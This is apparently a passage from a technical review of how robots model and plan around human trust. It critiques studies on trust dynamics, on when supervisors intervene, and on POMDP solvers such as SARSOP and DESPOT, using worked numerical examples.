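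A more likely cause is the data the researchers fitted their models to. The people supervising the shelf robot almost never stopped it from handling an easy object, whatever their trust, so nearly all the information about trust came from hard objects. "Low trust" in this model therefore means being ready to stop the robot from handling a hard object. Muir's questions are about the robot in general, and a person who has just seen a bottle land safely on the tray may give higher answers without feeling any better about the glass. That would fit Soh and colleagues' finding that changes in trust carry over less to harder tasks. But they also found that a demonstration changed people's trust even in a different category of task, although by less, so an effect of exactly zero is hard to believe.

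The best evidence on this comes from the same laboratory. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, had 11 people supervise the shelf task while they also followed a moving ball with a mouse. These participants rated their trust after every trial, on a scale with 11 points. The fitted model is again a straight line:

T′ = 0.92 T + B + noise

B is 0.76 after an easy success and 0.78 after a hard one. For someone whose trust is 3, an easy success adds 0.52 and a hard one 0.54 (own calculation). The difference between easy and hard almost disappears when the researchers use people's own ratings. However, the study has few participants, and the researchers also replaced the two levels with a continuous scale and added a second task, so we can't tell whether using ratings made the difference shrink. The data include both ratings and behaviour for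 every trial, so fitting the two-level model to the behaviour alone would show whether the difference comes back.

Mangalindan and colleagues asked people to rate their trust only when the robot had finished a shelf. The two-level estimates match those ratings, but the match can't show how a single easy success affected trust.

Low trust was also poorly represented in the data. No participant ever gave a rating of 0, 1 or 2 out of 10, and each person saw only about one failure with an easy object (own calculation). The data also have a selection problem, because a low-trust person's reaction to a hard success is recorded only if that person lets the robot try. Someone who stopped the robot at every hard object would add evidence that trust stays low after easy successes, but no evidence about hard ones. With everyone's data pooled, a few such people could make easy and hard successes appear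 to affect trust differently, even if nobody's trust responded differently to the two.

An easy success probably improves people's general opinion of the robot more than it increases their willingness to let it attempt something hard, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

### The effect of intervening

A person who takes over from a robot does not find out whether it would have succeeded, so there is no obvious reason for their trust to change. Chen and colleagues estimated close to no change, but Mangalindan and Srivastava found a larger effect. In their model, B is −0.12 after an intervention, −0.38 after an easy failure and −0.43 after a hard one. If trust is at 7, an intervention lowers trust by 0.68, compared with 0.94 and 0.99 for the two failures (own calculation).

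The factor of 0.92 reduces trust at every step, so trust can fall even when B is positive. For a request for help with a hard object, B is 0.52, which raises trust only when trust is below 6.5 (own calculation). Participants' average ratings were mostly around 7, so for many of them, asking for help would have slowed the decline in trust rather than reversed it.

Mangalindan and colleagues count both interventions and failures as bad experiences, so their two-level shelf model cannot show how the effects differ. In the delivery study, high trust fell to low 86 per cent of the time after people steered the robot by hand, more often than after a failure followed by any of the messages. The researchers suggest that choosing manual control reflects a lack of confidence and lowers trust further. Or the model may have wrongly classed some people as trusting until they took control. People with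 high trust hardly ever steered by hand in this model, so the estimate rests on very few cases.

### Crowd parameters and individual people

Chen and colleagues use one set of parameters for everyone, as do Mangalindan and colleagues. These parameters may not describe any one person accurately. If the robot's success with a bottle raises trust by two points in half of all people and has no effect on the rest, the average model predicts a one-point rise for everyone.

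For each participant, Guo and Yang used the distribution of parameters among the other 38 as a first guess. They then refined it with that person's own trust reports, collected after each of the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The typical error was 0.072, which fell to 0.059 when they asked after every second trial instead of every tenth and rose to 0.085 when they asked only every 25th. Extending the initial round of questions from five trials to 40 helped less, reducing the error from 0.076 to 0.068. Occasional questions throughout the work seem to be a better use of people's patience than a long session at the start.

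Some people did not fit the model. Guo and Yang call one group "oscillators", because their reported trust swung up and down, and another "disbelievers", because it stayed low. Four participants almost always reported very low trust, however well the drones performed. With people like that, a robot doesn't build trust by waiting to move the glass.

A compromise between modelling each person separately and using one model for everyone is to sort people into a few types. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) had 51 people supervise a simulated group of robots searching for survivors and report whenever their trust went up or down. Their model uses one line when the robots do better than expected and another when they do worse. They fitted it to each individual, to the whole population and to three clusters of similar people,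 using data from the first session, and tested it on the second. About 59 per cent of participants were "ambivalent", meaning their trust rose and fell at similar speeds. Another 33 per cent were "pessimistic", quick to lose trust and slow to regain it, and 8 per cent were the reverse. The common assumption that failures affect trust more than successes may therefore be wrong for many people.

Williams and colleagues compared the largest error each model made for any participant. As expected, the population model's largest error was bigger than that of the individual models. More surprisingly, the models for the pessimistic and optimistic clusters had smaller largest errors than the individual models. Williams and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because people behaved differently in the second session and each individual model had been fitted to the quirks of one person's first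 session. Cluster size may be another, simpler reason. The optimistic cluster has only about four members (own calculation), and if its figure covers only them, the largest of four errors will usually be smaller than the largest of 51.

People also differ in how they show trust. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) reports that when people worked with a robot on a chemistry task, the behavioural cues that best predicted trust varied between participants. The researchers plan a personalised model that weights each cue separately and updates its trust estimate during the task.

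A robot clearing five objects from a table has far too few observations to estimate a stranger's personal parameters. It has to start with the crowd's parameters and correct its estimate of the person's current trust as it goes. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* does something similar for drivers who meet the same robot car repeatedly. At each step, it shifts its estimate of how a driver sees the car slightly, with a small chance of resetting it to a random value, and then corrects it using the driver's reactions. The reset keeps the estimate from getting stuck when a driver differs from what the model predicted.

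## What an intervention tells the robot about trust

A robot uses Bayes' rule to correct its estimate of a person's trust based on what the person does. This requires a behaviour model that describes how differently people act when they trust the robot and when they don't.

### From trust to the decision to step in

In the model that Chen and colleagues use, trust sets the person's confidence bⱼ that the robot will succeed with object j. This confidence and the stakes together determine how likely the person is to let the robot act:

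P(let the robot act) = S(bⱼ rⱼˢ + (1 − bⱼ) rⱼᶠ), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here rⱼˢ and rⱼᶠ are the points for a success and a failure. The expression in brackets is the score the person can expect from staying put, and stepping in always scores zero. The formula is a softmax rule, under which people usually choose the better option but choose almost at random when the expected scores are close.

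For the wine glass, someone who thinks the robot has a 50 per cent chance of success expects to lose 3 points by not intervening, and lets it act only 5 per cent of the time. At 75 per cent confidence, the expected score is zero and the person lets the robot act half the time. At 90 per cent confidence, this rises to 86 per cent (own calculation).

The formula works less well when little is at stake. The expected score for a plastic bottle can never exceed 1, so under the formula even a person who is certain the robot will succeed would step in 27 per cent of the time (own calculation), which is hard to believe.

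The same problem appears in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021), which used these equations to predict when drivers take over from a self-driving car. Its points for passing an oncoming truck are the same as those for the bottle, so the formula again predicts takeovers at least 27 per cent of the time. None of the 22 people who rode in the simulator took over at the truck. If the formula were right, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand (own calculation). Multiplying the points by a fitted scale factor would let the formula predict more decisive choices.

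### How much trust improves the prediction

Chen and colleagues compared this model with a trust-free model, which uses the same formula but gives each object a fixed level of confidence. They scored both by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the choices people made. Values closer to zero are better. The model with trust scored −153.37, and the trust-free model scored −156.40.

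That gap of 3.03 is small. The trust model uses two coefficients per object instead of one confidence level, plus a parameter for noise in the questionnaire, so it has three or four extra parameters, depending on whether the noise parameter counts. Extra parameters nearly always improve a fit. Akaike's criterion, a common way to allow for this, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter. The two models then almost tie if there are three extra parameters, and the trust-free model scores higher if there are four (own calculation). This check is only approximate because Chen and colleagues fitted the models by Bayesian sampling rather than by searching for the single best set of values.

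The same two figures appear in the 2018 conference paper, which had 76 usable participants and a robot that always succeeded. The longer paper probably reused them without refitting the behaviour model to people who had seen the robot fail. If so, the fit covers 380 decisions, and the model with trust assigned a typical probability of 66.8 per cent to the choice the participant made, compared with 66.3 per cent for the model without trust (own calculation).

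The raw data offer somewhat better support. Chen and colleagues also plot how often people intervened at each level of reported trust. People intervened less as trust rose, and the drop was steepest for the glass. The trust model fits these rates more closely than the trust-free model, which predicts the same rate at every level of trust.

The gap is much larger in the driving data. Sheng and colleagues had 100 people watch videos from the driver's seat as a simulated car approached a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Each person made nine decisions about whether to take over and rated their trust before each one. The model of these decisions had a log-likelihood of −359.37 with trust and −446.83 without it, an improvement of 87 that a few extra parameters cannot explain. Including trust raises the typical probability the model gives to the choice a person actually made from 61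 to 67 per cent (own calculation).

But the trust model's better predictions could have come from differences between people. Suppose that half the participants always reported low trust and always took over, while the other half always reported high trust and never did. The trust model would predict interventions much better than the trust-free model, which assumes everyone has the same confidence in the robot, even though nobody's trust had changed. A robot that plans to build trust needs evidence that the same person intervenes less when their trust goes up. A fairer comparison would start with a model that gives each person a fixed tendency to take over, then test whether adding changes in trust improves its predictions.

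Reported trust does not always predict behaviour so well. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed how strongly people's trust in automation correlates with their use of it, and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. The format of the driving study may have strengthened the link. Participants only had to imagine being the driver, and they had just answered four questions about their trust, so some may have picked the answer consistent with their ratings.

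### What one action reveals

Suppose a table holds a bottle and a wine glass, and a person's trust in the robot is either high or low. The robot initially assigns probability 0.3 to high trust. If it reaches for the glass, the person lets it act with probability 0.8 at high trust and 0.2 at low trust. If it reaches for the bottle, the probability is 0.9 at both levels.

Suppose the robot reaches for the glass and the person does nothing. Bayes' rule gives

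P(high | lets it act) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63

If the person intervenes instead, the belief falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or 0.10. With the bottle it stays at 0.3 whatever the person does, because both kinds of person react the same way (own calculation). The robot therefore has to try something risky to learn how far someone trusts it.

When the robot reaches for the glass, it learns from the person's reaction how much they trusted it at that moment. Its belief will rise from 0.3 to 0.63 with probability 0.38 or fall to 0.10 with probability 0.62, so the average stays at 0.3. Reaching doesn't raise trust by itself, because trust changes afterwards, once the person has seen the result.

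In the formula from Chen and colleagues, the stakes limit how much the robot can learn. Going from no confidence to full confidence changes the expected score by 1 point for a bottle, 6 for the can and 12 for the glass. A person letting the robot take a bottle can favour high trust over low trust by odds of at most 1.5 to 1 (own calculation). The can is a useful compromise when the glass is likely to break, which is why the robot tries the can first in one simulation.

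Two experiments give rates estimated from real behaviour. In the shelf-collecting study, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated how often people let the robot carry on, and *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* gives the matching rates for sending a robot with medicine:

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf, easy object | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Shelf, hard object | 0.94 | 0.43 |
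| Delivery to one room | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Delivery to several rooms | 0.91 | 0.46 |

On the shelves, the robot learns much about trust only from the hard objects. An intervention at an easy object would be strong evidence of low trust, but people stopped the robot there only 0.6 per cent of the time. In the delivery study, the robot can tell the two groups apart even on the easy task.

The scoring probably explains the difference. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, whereas steering the robot by hand earned a guaranteed 30. Sending the robot therefore gave a higher expected score only if its chance of success was above 87 per cent, for easy and hard deliveries alike (own calculation). An easy task can be informative if the penalty for failure is large enough or the alternative is attractive enough. The robot's real success rate was 75 per cent, so people would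 have scored more on average by steering every time. Those in the high-trust state trusted the robot too much, unless the effort of steering mattered to them.

### Evidence of low trust or just a bad experience

An intervention should affect the robot's belief about trust in two ways. It is evidence that trust was already low, and it may lower trust further. The belief update that Mangalindan and colleagues published for the shelf robot includes only the second effect. It treats an intervention as a bad experience, like a failure, and leaves out how likely the person's action is at each level of trust.

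This makes a large difference to the result. The study estimates that 82 per cent of people start with high trust. Starting from a belief of 0.82, one event with a hard object would change it as follows (own calculation):

| Event | Printed update | Update that also uses the person's action |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tries and succeeds | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Robot tries and fails | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Person intervenes | 0.57 | 0.30 |

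With the printed formula, the robot reaches the same belief about someone who refused to let it try as about someone who let it try and saw it fail, so the robot overestimates the trust of the person who refused. The omission affects only the running estimate, not the fitted parameters, because the algorithm that estimated those parameters used people's actions as its main evidence.

In their later study with the moving ball, Mangalindan and Srivastava did use interventions as evidence. They tracked trust with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses about the hidden state and gives more weight to those that best predict what the person does. The filter did not need trust ratings while the robot was working.

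### Whether the hidden state is trust

Chen et al. and Sheng et al. tied their hidden variable to a trust questionnaire when they fitted their models. In the shelf and delivery studies, the researchers instead fitted two hidden states to behaviour alone and named them high and low trust. Anything that changes slowly and makes people step in more often could produce a similar pattern.

Mangalindan and colleagues checked the name against the ratings, from 0 to 10, that participants gave after each shelf. They calculated the model's probability of high trust at the same moments and took the median for each rating. The medians rose with the ratings, and the researchers fitted a curve through them. The delivery study repeated the check with ratings from 1 to 10 after every trial, averaged in groups of three. The two curves give these probabilities of high trust (own calculation):

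| Reported trust | Shelf study | Delivery study |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Both studies conclude that the estimates are "isomorphic" to reported trust, meaning that one maps closely onto the other. That claim is too strong for the shelf study. The curve is almost flat above a rating of 6, so the estimate is nearly the same for mild approval as for complete trust. It is steepest at a rating of 2.9, and nobody gave a rating of 0, 1 or 2. Medians also hide the scatter, which was wide in the middle of the scale. The delivery curve is better evidence because it rises across most of the scale, but it comes from only 15 people.

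How the shelf estimates were calculated is another weakness. If Mangalindan and colleagues used their printed update for this check, the estimates depended on the record of successes, failures, requests for help and interventions, but gave no extra weight to what an intervention reveals about trust. A match between the estimates and the ratings would then support the trust dynamics more than the behaviour model.

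Because the low ratings are missing, people in the low-trust state were probably doubtful rather than distrustful. They still let the robot try hard objects 43 per cent of the time, with a standard error of 15 points. Participants also rated how much they had relied on the robot. The line fitted to those ratings, 0.63 × trust + 3.27, predicts 5.2 out of 10 for someone whose trust is only 3 (own calculation). We can only guess from these milder cases how someone who truly distrusts the robot would behave.

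### Caution, boredom and knowledge of the task

A cautious person may stop a robot that they trust. Suppose somebody thinks the robot has an 85 per cent chance of handling the glass safely, but counts a breakage as twice as bad as its official penalty in points. Under the softmax formula, they would let the robot act 46 per cent of the time instead of 77 per cent. A robot that assumed they used the official points would infer from the lower rate that their confidence was 74 per cent (own calculation). Over a long collaboration, it could notice that this person keeps intervening after many successes, but it can't do so when the table has only one glass.

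Boredom has the opposite effect, because a person who isn't watching does not intervene. Mangalindan and colleagues excluded six of their 39 participants for behaviour such as constantly checking their phones or failing to follow basic instructions. A robot at work could not exclude such people, and it might mistake their lack of intervention for trust.

Being busy can have the same effect. When people had to follow the moving ball as well as supervise the robot, they interrupted it at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study without the ball. The participants were different, so the second task may not account for the whole drop. Within the ball study, Mangalindan and Srivastava modelled the chance of letting the robot try a hard object as

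S(0.20 × trust + 0.40 × engagement − 2.7)

where engagement, on a scale from 0 to 10, reflects how well the person was following the ball. For someone with trust of 7 and engagement of 8.5, the chance is 89 per cent. It falls to 79 per cent if trust drops by four points and to 62 per cent if engagement does (own calculation). On these estimates, attention to the ball matters twice as much per point as trust.

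However, engagement is not fully separate from trust. People who distrust the robot tend to watch it, and their score with the ball suffers. Mangalindan and Srivastava suggest that engagement could be used to measure trust. A robot that infers both trust and engagement from behaviour will have trouble telling a suspicious supervisor from one who has lost interest in the ball.

A person's knowledge of the task can also affect whether they intervene. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) lists the accuracy of the automation, the difficulty of the task and previous experience alongside trust as influences on how much people depend on automation. A behaviour model can allow for difficulty by using separate rates for easy and hard tasks, as the models here do, but it cannot allow for something only the person knows, such as that the glass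 is already cracked.

People may also express the same trust in different ways. Chen and colleagues use a single behaviour model, but acknowledge that one that adapts to different types of people would be more appropriate. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes two models of how people with low trust respond to a robot's advice. In one they ignore it, and in the other they do the opposite.

More kinds of evidence would help to separate these causes. Physiological sensors could provide some, but Mangalindan and colleagues point out that equipment such as a cap that records brain activity limits where they can be used. Body language needs no such equipment, and *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* reports that it can predict which of two robot movements a person would trust more. A robot that could detect where the supervisor was looking could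 at least avoid treating a missing intervention as a sign of trust when the supervisor wasn't watching.

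## How the robot computes a plan

The robot uses its belief about a person's trust to choose its next action. The best choice depends on what the robot can do afterwards, which depends on how the person reacts and how their trust changes. Planners account for this by computing a value for every belief the robot might come to hold.

### The value of a belief

Let V(x, b) be the highest total reward the robot can expect from now on if the visible state is x and its belief about trust is b. This value obeys the Bellman equation, which Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, give in a general form for beliefs. For a trust-POMDP it becomes

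V(x, b) = maxₐ { R(x, b, a) + γ Σₒ p(o | x, b, a) V(x′, b′) }

R is the immediate reward, averaged over the levels of trust the person might have. After taking action a, the robot observes o, which is whether the person intervened and, if not, how the attempt ended. For each possible o, the robot can calculate in advance the belief b′ it would then hold. Using the equation, it weights the value of each b′ by the probability of reaching it, adds the immediate reward and picks the action with the highest total.

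The planner works backwards from an empty table, which has a value of zero. From there, it computes the values of all tables with one object left, then two, and so on.

The value must depend on the belief because the same table is worth different amounts with different people. Suppose that only the wine glass is left, that a success scores 3 points and that the robot never drops anything. If a person with high trust lets the robot take the glass with probability 0.8, the table is worth 2.4 points with that person. If a person with low trust does so with probability 0.2, it is worth 0.6. A robot that believes there is a 0.3 probability that the person has high trust expects 0.3 × 2.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 1.14 points.

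### Bottle first or glass first

These numbers come from the earlier example with a bottle and a glass, where people let the robot take the bottle with probability 0.9 whether their trust is low or high. To compare plans, suppose that the bottle is worth 1 point and that watching the robot succeed turns low trust into high with probability g = 0.5. Also assume that high trust stays high, that interventions don't change trust, and that points earned later count as much as points earned earlier. All results for this example and its variants are this report's own calculations.

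If the robot starts with the glass, it expects 1.14 points for the glass and 0.9 for the bottle, or 2.04 in total.

If the robot starts with the bottle, it earns an average of 0.9 points from that move. Nine times in ten, the person watches the robot succeed, and the probability of high trust rises from 0.3 to 0.65. Otherwise it stays at 0.3, so the average is 0.615. The person then lets the robot take the glass with probability 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.615 = 0.569, which adds an average of 1.707 points and brings the expected total to 2.607.

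Starting with the bottle therefore gains 0.567 points, all of them from the glass. For any value of g, the gain is

3 × (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.9 × 0.7 × g = 1.134g

The glass is worth 3 points, and high trust raises the chance that the person lets the robot take it by 0.6. The other factors are the chance that the person watches the robot succeed with the bottle (0.9), the chance that their trust was low to begin with (0.7) and the chance that the success raises it (g).

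If g is zero, which the shelf-collecting study estimated for easy successes, the order makes no difference. With g = 0.18, a value that the study's data do not rule out, starting with the bottle would add 0.20 points. A robot that discounted later points slightly, with γ = 0.99, would start with the glass at g = 0 but switch to the bottle once g exceeded about 0.002. A one-step policy always starts with the glass because its immediate reward is 1.14 points, compared with 0.9 for the bottle.

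The same formula limits how much time and energy the robot should use to demonstrate its ability. Suppose the table holds only the glass, and the robot can first lift an unbreakable cup and put it back. This scores nothing, but people react to it as they would to the bottle. The demonstration raises the expected score from the glass by 1.134g, or 0.567 points when g is 0.5, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for its time and energy is smaller than this gain. If the person has already watched the robot move a bottle, a demonstration adds only 0.28 points, because the chance that their trust is still low has halved to 0.35.

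### Earning, revealing and changing at once

With a bottle and a glass, the robot gains nothing from learning about the person's trust, because it will reach for both objects anyway. Information about trust becomes useful when it could change what the robot does later.

Suppose the table holds two glasses, and the robot can leave either one to the person for a guaranteed 1.2 points, with no effect on trust. Reaching for a glass earns only 1.14 on average, so a robot that plans only one step ahead leaves both to the person and scores 2.40. The best plan, which scores 2.67 on average, is to reach for the first glass. If the person allows it, the probability of high trust rises to 0.63, and then to 0.82 after the robot succeeds, so the robot reaches for the second glass too. If the person intervenes, the probability falls to 0.10 and the robot leaves them the second glass.

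The first reach earns 1.14 points. Knowing how the person reacted to it also helps the robot with its next decision, raising the expected score for the second glass from 1.20 to 1.40. The effect of the success on the person's trust raises that score further, to 1.53.

Chen and colleagues describe a robot with two objectives. It tries to earn reward, and it tries to reveal and change the person's trust so that later actions earn more. Both objectives enter the Bellman equation as points, the first through R and the second through V(x′, b′), so the robot doesn't need a separate rule for balancing them.

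### Lines instead of infinitely many beliefs

There are infinitely many beliefs even with two levels of trust, so a computer cannot store a value for each one. A useful fact is that the expected score of any fixed plan is a straight line in the belief. If b is the probability of high trust, the two plans for the bottle and the glass score

glass first: 1.5 + 1.8b
bottle first: 2.31 + 0.99b

A solver needs to store only the values at the two ends of each line: 1.5 and 3.3 for the glass, 2.31 and 3.3 for the bottle. A list like this, with one number for each hidden state, is called an α-vector, and the solver stores it with the first action of its plan. To choose an action, the robot finds the α-vector that gives the highest score at its current belief. The glass-first line lies below the bottle-first line except at b = 1, where they meet, so the robot never needs it and the solver can discard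 it.

For the second glass, both lines are needed. Reaching scores 0.6 + 1.8b and leaving the glass to the person scores 1.2, so reaching is better only when b is above 1/3. The person's reaction to the first glass is valuable because it moves the belief from 0.3 to either above or below 1/3, which determines the best action for the second.

The number of possible plans that depend on what the robot observes grows exponentially with the number of steps. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) calls this the curse of history. Finding an exact solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Practical solvers therefore look for good approximations.

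### SARSOP

Chen and colleagues computed their robot's policy with a solver that Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee introduced in *SARSOP* (2008). This point-based solver improves the plan at a sample of beliefs instead of at all of them. The difficulty is choosing the sample. In the bottle-and-glass example, the robot starts with a belief of 0.3, and its belief before the second move can only be 0.10, 0.65 or 0.82, depending on what it reaches for and how the person reacts. If it follows the best plan, only 0.3 and 0.65 can arise. SARSOP is designed to focus its computation on the beliefs that an optimal robot could reach.

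Of course, the solver doesn't know the optimal plan in advance. It gets round this by keeping two estimates of the value, one certainly too high or exactly right and the other certainly too low or exactly right. The high one can come from pretending that the hidden state is visible, and the low one from repeating a single action for ever. It then goes through three steps over and over:

1. Starting from the initial belief, it follows the action with the highest upper estimate and the observation that contributes most to the gap between the estimates, and adds the beliefs it passes through to the sample.
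2. Working back from these beliefs, it applies the Bellman equation and creates new α-vectors. An α-vector made at one belief gives a score at every other belief as well, so a single calculation can improve the plan in many places.
3. It drops any action whose upper estimate is below another action's lower estimate, along with all the beliefs that follow from it, and any α-vector that is no longer the best near a sampled belief.

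The solver stops when the gap at the initial belief is small enough or time runs out. Kurniawati and colleagues report that it found a good policy for a pursuit game with 870 states in 6 seconds on an ordinary computer. One of the fastest other solvers had not found one as good after two hours. Their largest problem, with 15,517 states, took 90 minutes.

The table task is small by comparison, with 224 combinations of table state and trust level. It's easier still because the robot can see everything except trust. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues store a separate set of α-vectors for each visible state. For the table task, this would mean 32 sets of seven-number vectors instead of one set of 224-number vectors (own calculation). Storing the vectors this way made a leading point-based solver many times faster on standard test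 problems.

Researchers still use SARSOP for problems of moderate size. *Optimizing Task Completion Time Updates Using POMDPs* (2026) uses it to decide when to announce a new completion time, and *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses it to compute near-optimal baselines.

### A grid of beliefs

For the shelf-collecting robot, Mangalindan and colleagues used a simpler method. With two levels of trust, the belief is a single number, so they divided its range into a finite set of points and treated each one as an ordinary visible state. This turns the POMDP into an MDP, which they solved with value iteration. Value iteration starts with any guess at the value of each state, applies the Bellman equation to every state, and repeats until the values stop changing. Under the resulting policy, the robot asks for help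 with a hard object unless trust is probably high.

The method is easy to program, and there is little reason to use anything else with two levels of trust. It quickly becomes impractical as levels are added, because the grid grows so fast. With probabilities in steps of one percentage point, each arrangement of the table needs 101 grid points for two levels and about 1.7 billion for seven (own calculation).

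The flaw in the printed belief update also affects the plan, because Mangalindan and colleagues used that update to compute how the belief changes. A plan computed this way accounts for how an attempt would change trust, but not for the value of what the robot would learn about the person it is working with. In the example with two glasses, this would remove the 0.20 points that the information is worth.

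### Planning while the robot works

SARSOP and the grid method compute the whole policy before the robot starts. An online planner computes only the next action from the current belief, then plans again after each step. It builds a tree to a certain depth, branching on each action and then on each observation, and applies the Bellman equation from the leaves back to the root.

For five objects, this is feasible without approximation. The table task can run in at most 29,160 ways, as calculated earlier, and a computer can go through them all almost instantly. With ten different objects, there would be about 214 billion ways (own calculation).

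DESPOT, the planner that Ye and colleagues developed, keeps the tree manageable by sampling. It draws a fixed number of scenarios, usually 500, each consisting of a starting state drawn from the current belief and a series of random numbers that determine every later chance event. In the table task, a scenario might contain a person with trust at level 3 who would let the robot take the first bottle and then stop it when it reaches for the glass. The planner tries every action in every scenario, but follows only the observations that occur in at least one of them. With A actions, O observations, depth D and K scenarios, the full tree has on the order of AᴰOᴰ beliefs, and the sampled tree has on the order of AᴰK.

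A plan can fit the 500 scenarios too closely and do badly in others, so DESPOT slightly penalizes complicated plans. Its performance guarantee also requires that a good, simple plan exist. This seems likely when clearing a table, where moving bottles until trust is high enough and then moving the glass would already do well.

Ye and colleagues compared DESPOT, with one second of thinking time per step, with SARSOP on standard test problems. Higher scores are better:

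| Problem | States | Observations | SARSOP | DESPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 870 | 30 | −6.03 | −6.23 |
| Laser Tag | 4,830 | 1.5 million | out of memory | −8.45 |
| Rock Sample, small | 12,544 | 3 | 21.47 | 20.93 |
| Rock Sample, medium | 247,808 | 3 | 21.56 | 21.75 |
| Rock Sample, large | 7.4 million | 3 | out of memory | 18.64 |
| Pocman | about 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 | out of memory | 317.78 |

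Laser Tag has fewer states than the small Rock Sample problem, but it has too many observations for SARSOP to handle. A trust-POMDP has very few observations if the robot only registers whether the person intervenes. If the robot also used gaze, posture and reaction times, there could be millions of possible observations, and a solver like DESPOT would be the better choice. DESPOT has worked on a real vehicle, a self-driving golf cart among pedestrians.

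### Short cuts that lose the value of information

Some planners save time by making a simplifying assumption about what the robot will know in the future. A well-known example, QMDP, assumes that the hidden state will become fully visible after the next step. According to *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), several earlier methods for influencing people amount to this approximation.

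In the example with two glasses, suppose that trust cannot change (g = 0). The best plan is still to reach for the first glass and use the person's reaction to decide what to do about the second, which earns 2.54 points on average. QMDP treats the person's trust as known by the second glass whatever the robot does first, so it gives no value to actions that reveal trust. Under QMDP, the robot leaves both glasses to the person and earns 2.40 points, less than the 2.76 that QMDP predicted.

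*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* simplifies its predictions differently. At each step, its planner samples 100 sequences of five actions and predicts their outcomes. It excludes any sequence that is too risky for the driving task itself. The robot tracks the driver's view of it with a particle filter, but uses only the average estimate in its predictions. Planning takes about 0.11 seconds per step, which was fast enough for the researchers to run it on a real car. They rejected solvers that search full belief trees because those were too slow for continuous driving.

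This planner can account for how an action will change whether the driver expects the car to yield, because the average it uses can change. But the average doesn't show how uncertain the robot is, so the planner can't predict that an action would resolve that uncertainty. With two glasses and fixed trust, a planner that used only the average would also leave both glasses to the person. This may matter less on the road, where the car constantly learns about the driver without taking special actions to do so.

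In Mangalindan and Srivastava's study with the moving ball, the robot also looked five steps ahead, carried out the first step and planned again. Five steps would cover the whole table task. A short look-ahead is a problem only when trust takes longer than that to build or the risky object is further away.

A robot could also learn a policy by trial and error. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) does this for an organisation and the members of its community, whose trust is private. The program starts by treating every level of trust as equally likely for each member, then updates these probabilities and uses the average as its prediction. The policies it learned were fairer and increased trust, especially when the organisation was keen to save resources. The researchers suspect this is because the cautious estimates avoided extremes. It would be impractical for a household robot to practise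 on thousands of real people, so it would have to learn with simulated ones. Simulating them would require the same trust dynamics and behaviour model as a trust-POMDP.

### Requirements on trust itself

The planners so far treat trust only as a means to a higher score. Yu and colleagues wanted to state requirements on trust directly, such as those for the self-driving car that has to visit three junctions. They write them in a version of distribution temporal logic. A temporal logic adds words such as "until" and "eventually" to ordinary "and", "or" and "not", and this one also allows conditions on a belief. The route requirement has the form

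(not LOWTRUST) until eventually (G, then eventually (J, then eventually (L and HIGHTRUST)))

G, J and L are the junctions. HIGHTRUST is true when the robot assigns a total probability of more than one half to trust levels 6 and 7.

A program first translates the formula into an automaton, which works like a checklist that tracks the car's progress. The planner adds the position on the checklist to the state. The value of a state is now the probability of completing the checklist from there, so the upper estimate starts at 1 everywhere. The lower estimate starts at 1 where the checklist is already complete and at 0 elsewhere. Repeated updates narrow the gap between the two estimates to at most 0.01.

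Existing solvers needed changes to do this. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) had used SARSOP with temporal logic, but for conditions on the state rather than on beliefs about it. Rewards for each level of trust cannot reproduce a condition that becomes true when a belief crosses a threshold.

The printed definition of LOWTRUST has a mistake. It makes LOWTRUST true only if the probability of trust level 1 is greater than 1, which is impossible, so "not LOWTRUST" always holds. If the software used the same definition, the results concern only the route and the trust at its end.

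For two such requirements on the same map, the planner found maximum probabilities of 0.836 and 0.729. The precision of 0.01 applies to the calculation, not to how well the model describes real drivers. In the example of the bottle and the glass, suppose a designer requires high trust to be more likely than not when the robot reaches for the glass. With g = 0.5, starting with the bottle meets this requirement 90 per cent of the time, because the belief rises to 0.65 whenever the person watches. If g is really zero, the robot will still calculate 0.65, but only 30 per cent of people will have high trust. Their reactions to the bottle can't correct the error, since they are the same at both trust levels. The error doesn't lower the plan's score, which is 2.04 in either order, but it makes the guarantee false. The guarantee would be true for any g above 0.29, and a designer could publish such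 a limit together with the probability.

Yu and colleagues tested their policies on 21 people in a driving simulator. The policies met the requirements for 18 people on one route and 17 on the other (86 and 81 per cent), which the researchers take as validation. With so few people, the true rates could lie between about 64 and 97 per cent on the first route and 58 and 95 per cent on the second (own calculation). The check also relied on the model it was testing, because the robot's belief, which came from that model, determined whether trust was high enough at the end.

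The comparison with the shortest route is also weak. Drives met the requirements 85 per cent of the time with the trust-aware policy and 77.5 per cent with the shortest route, and the researchers report no significance test. These percentages are consistent with 34 and 31 drives out of 40, a difference of three, although 21 drivers on two routes would make 42 drives (own calculation).

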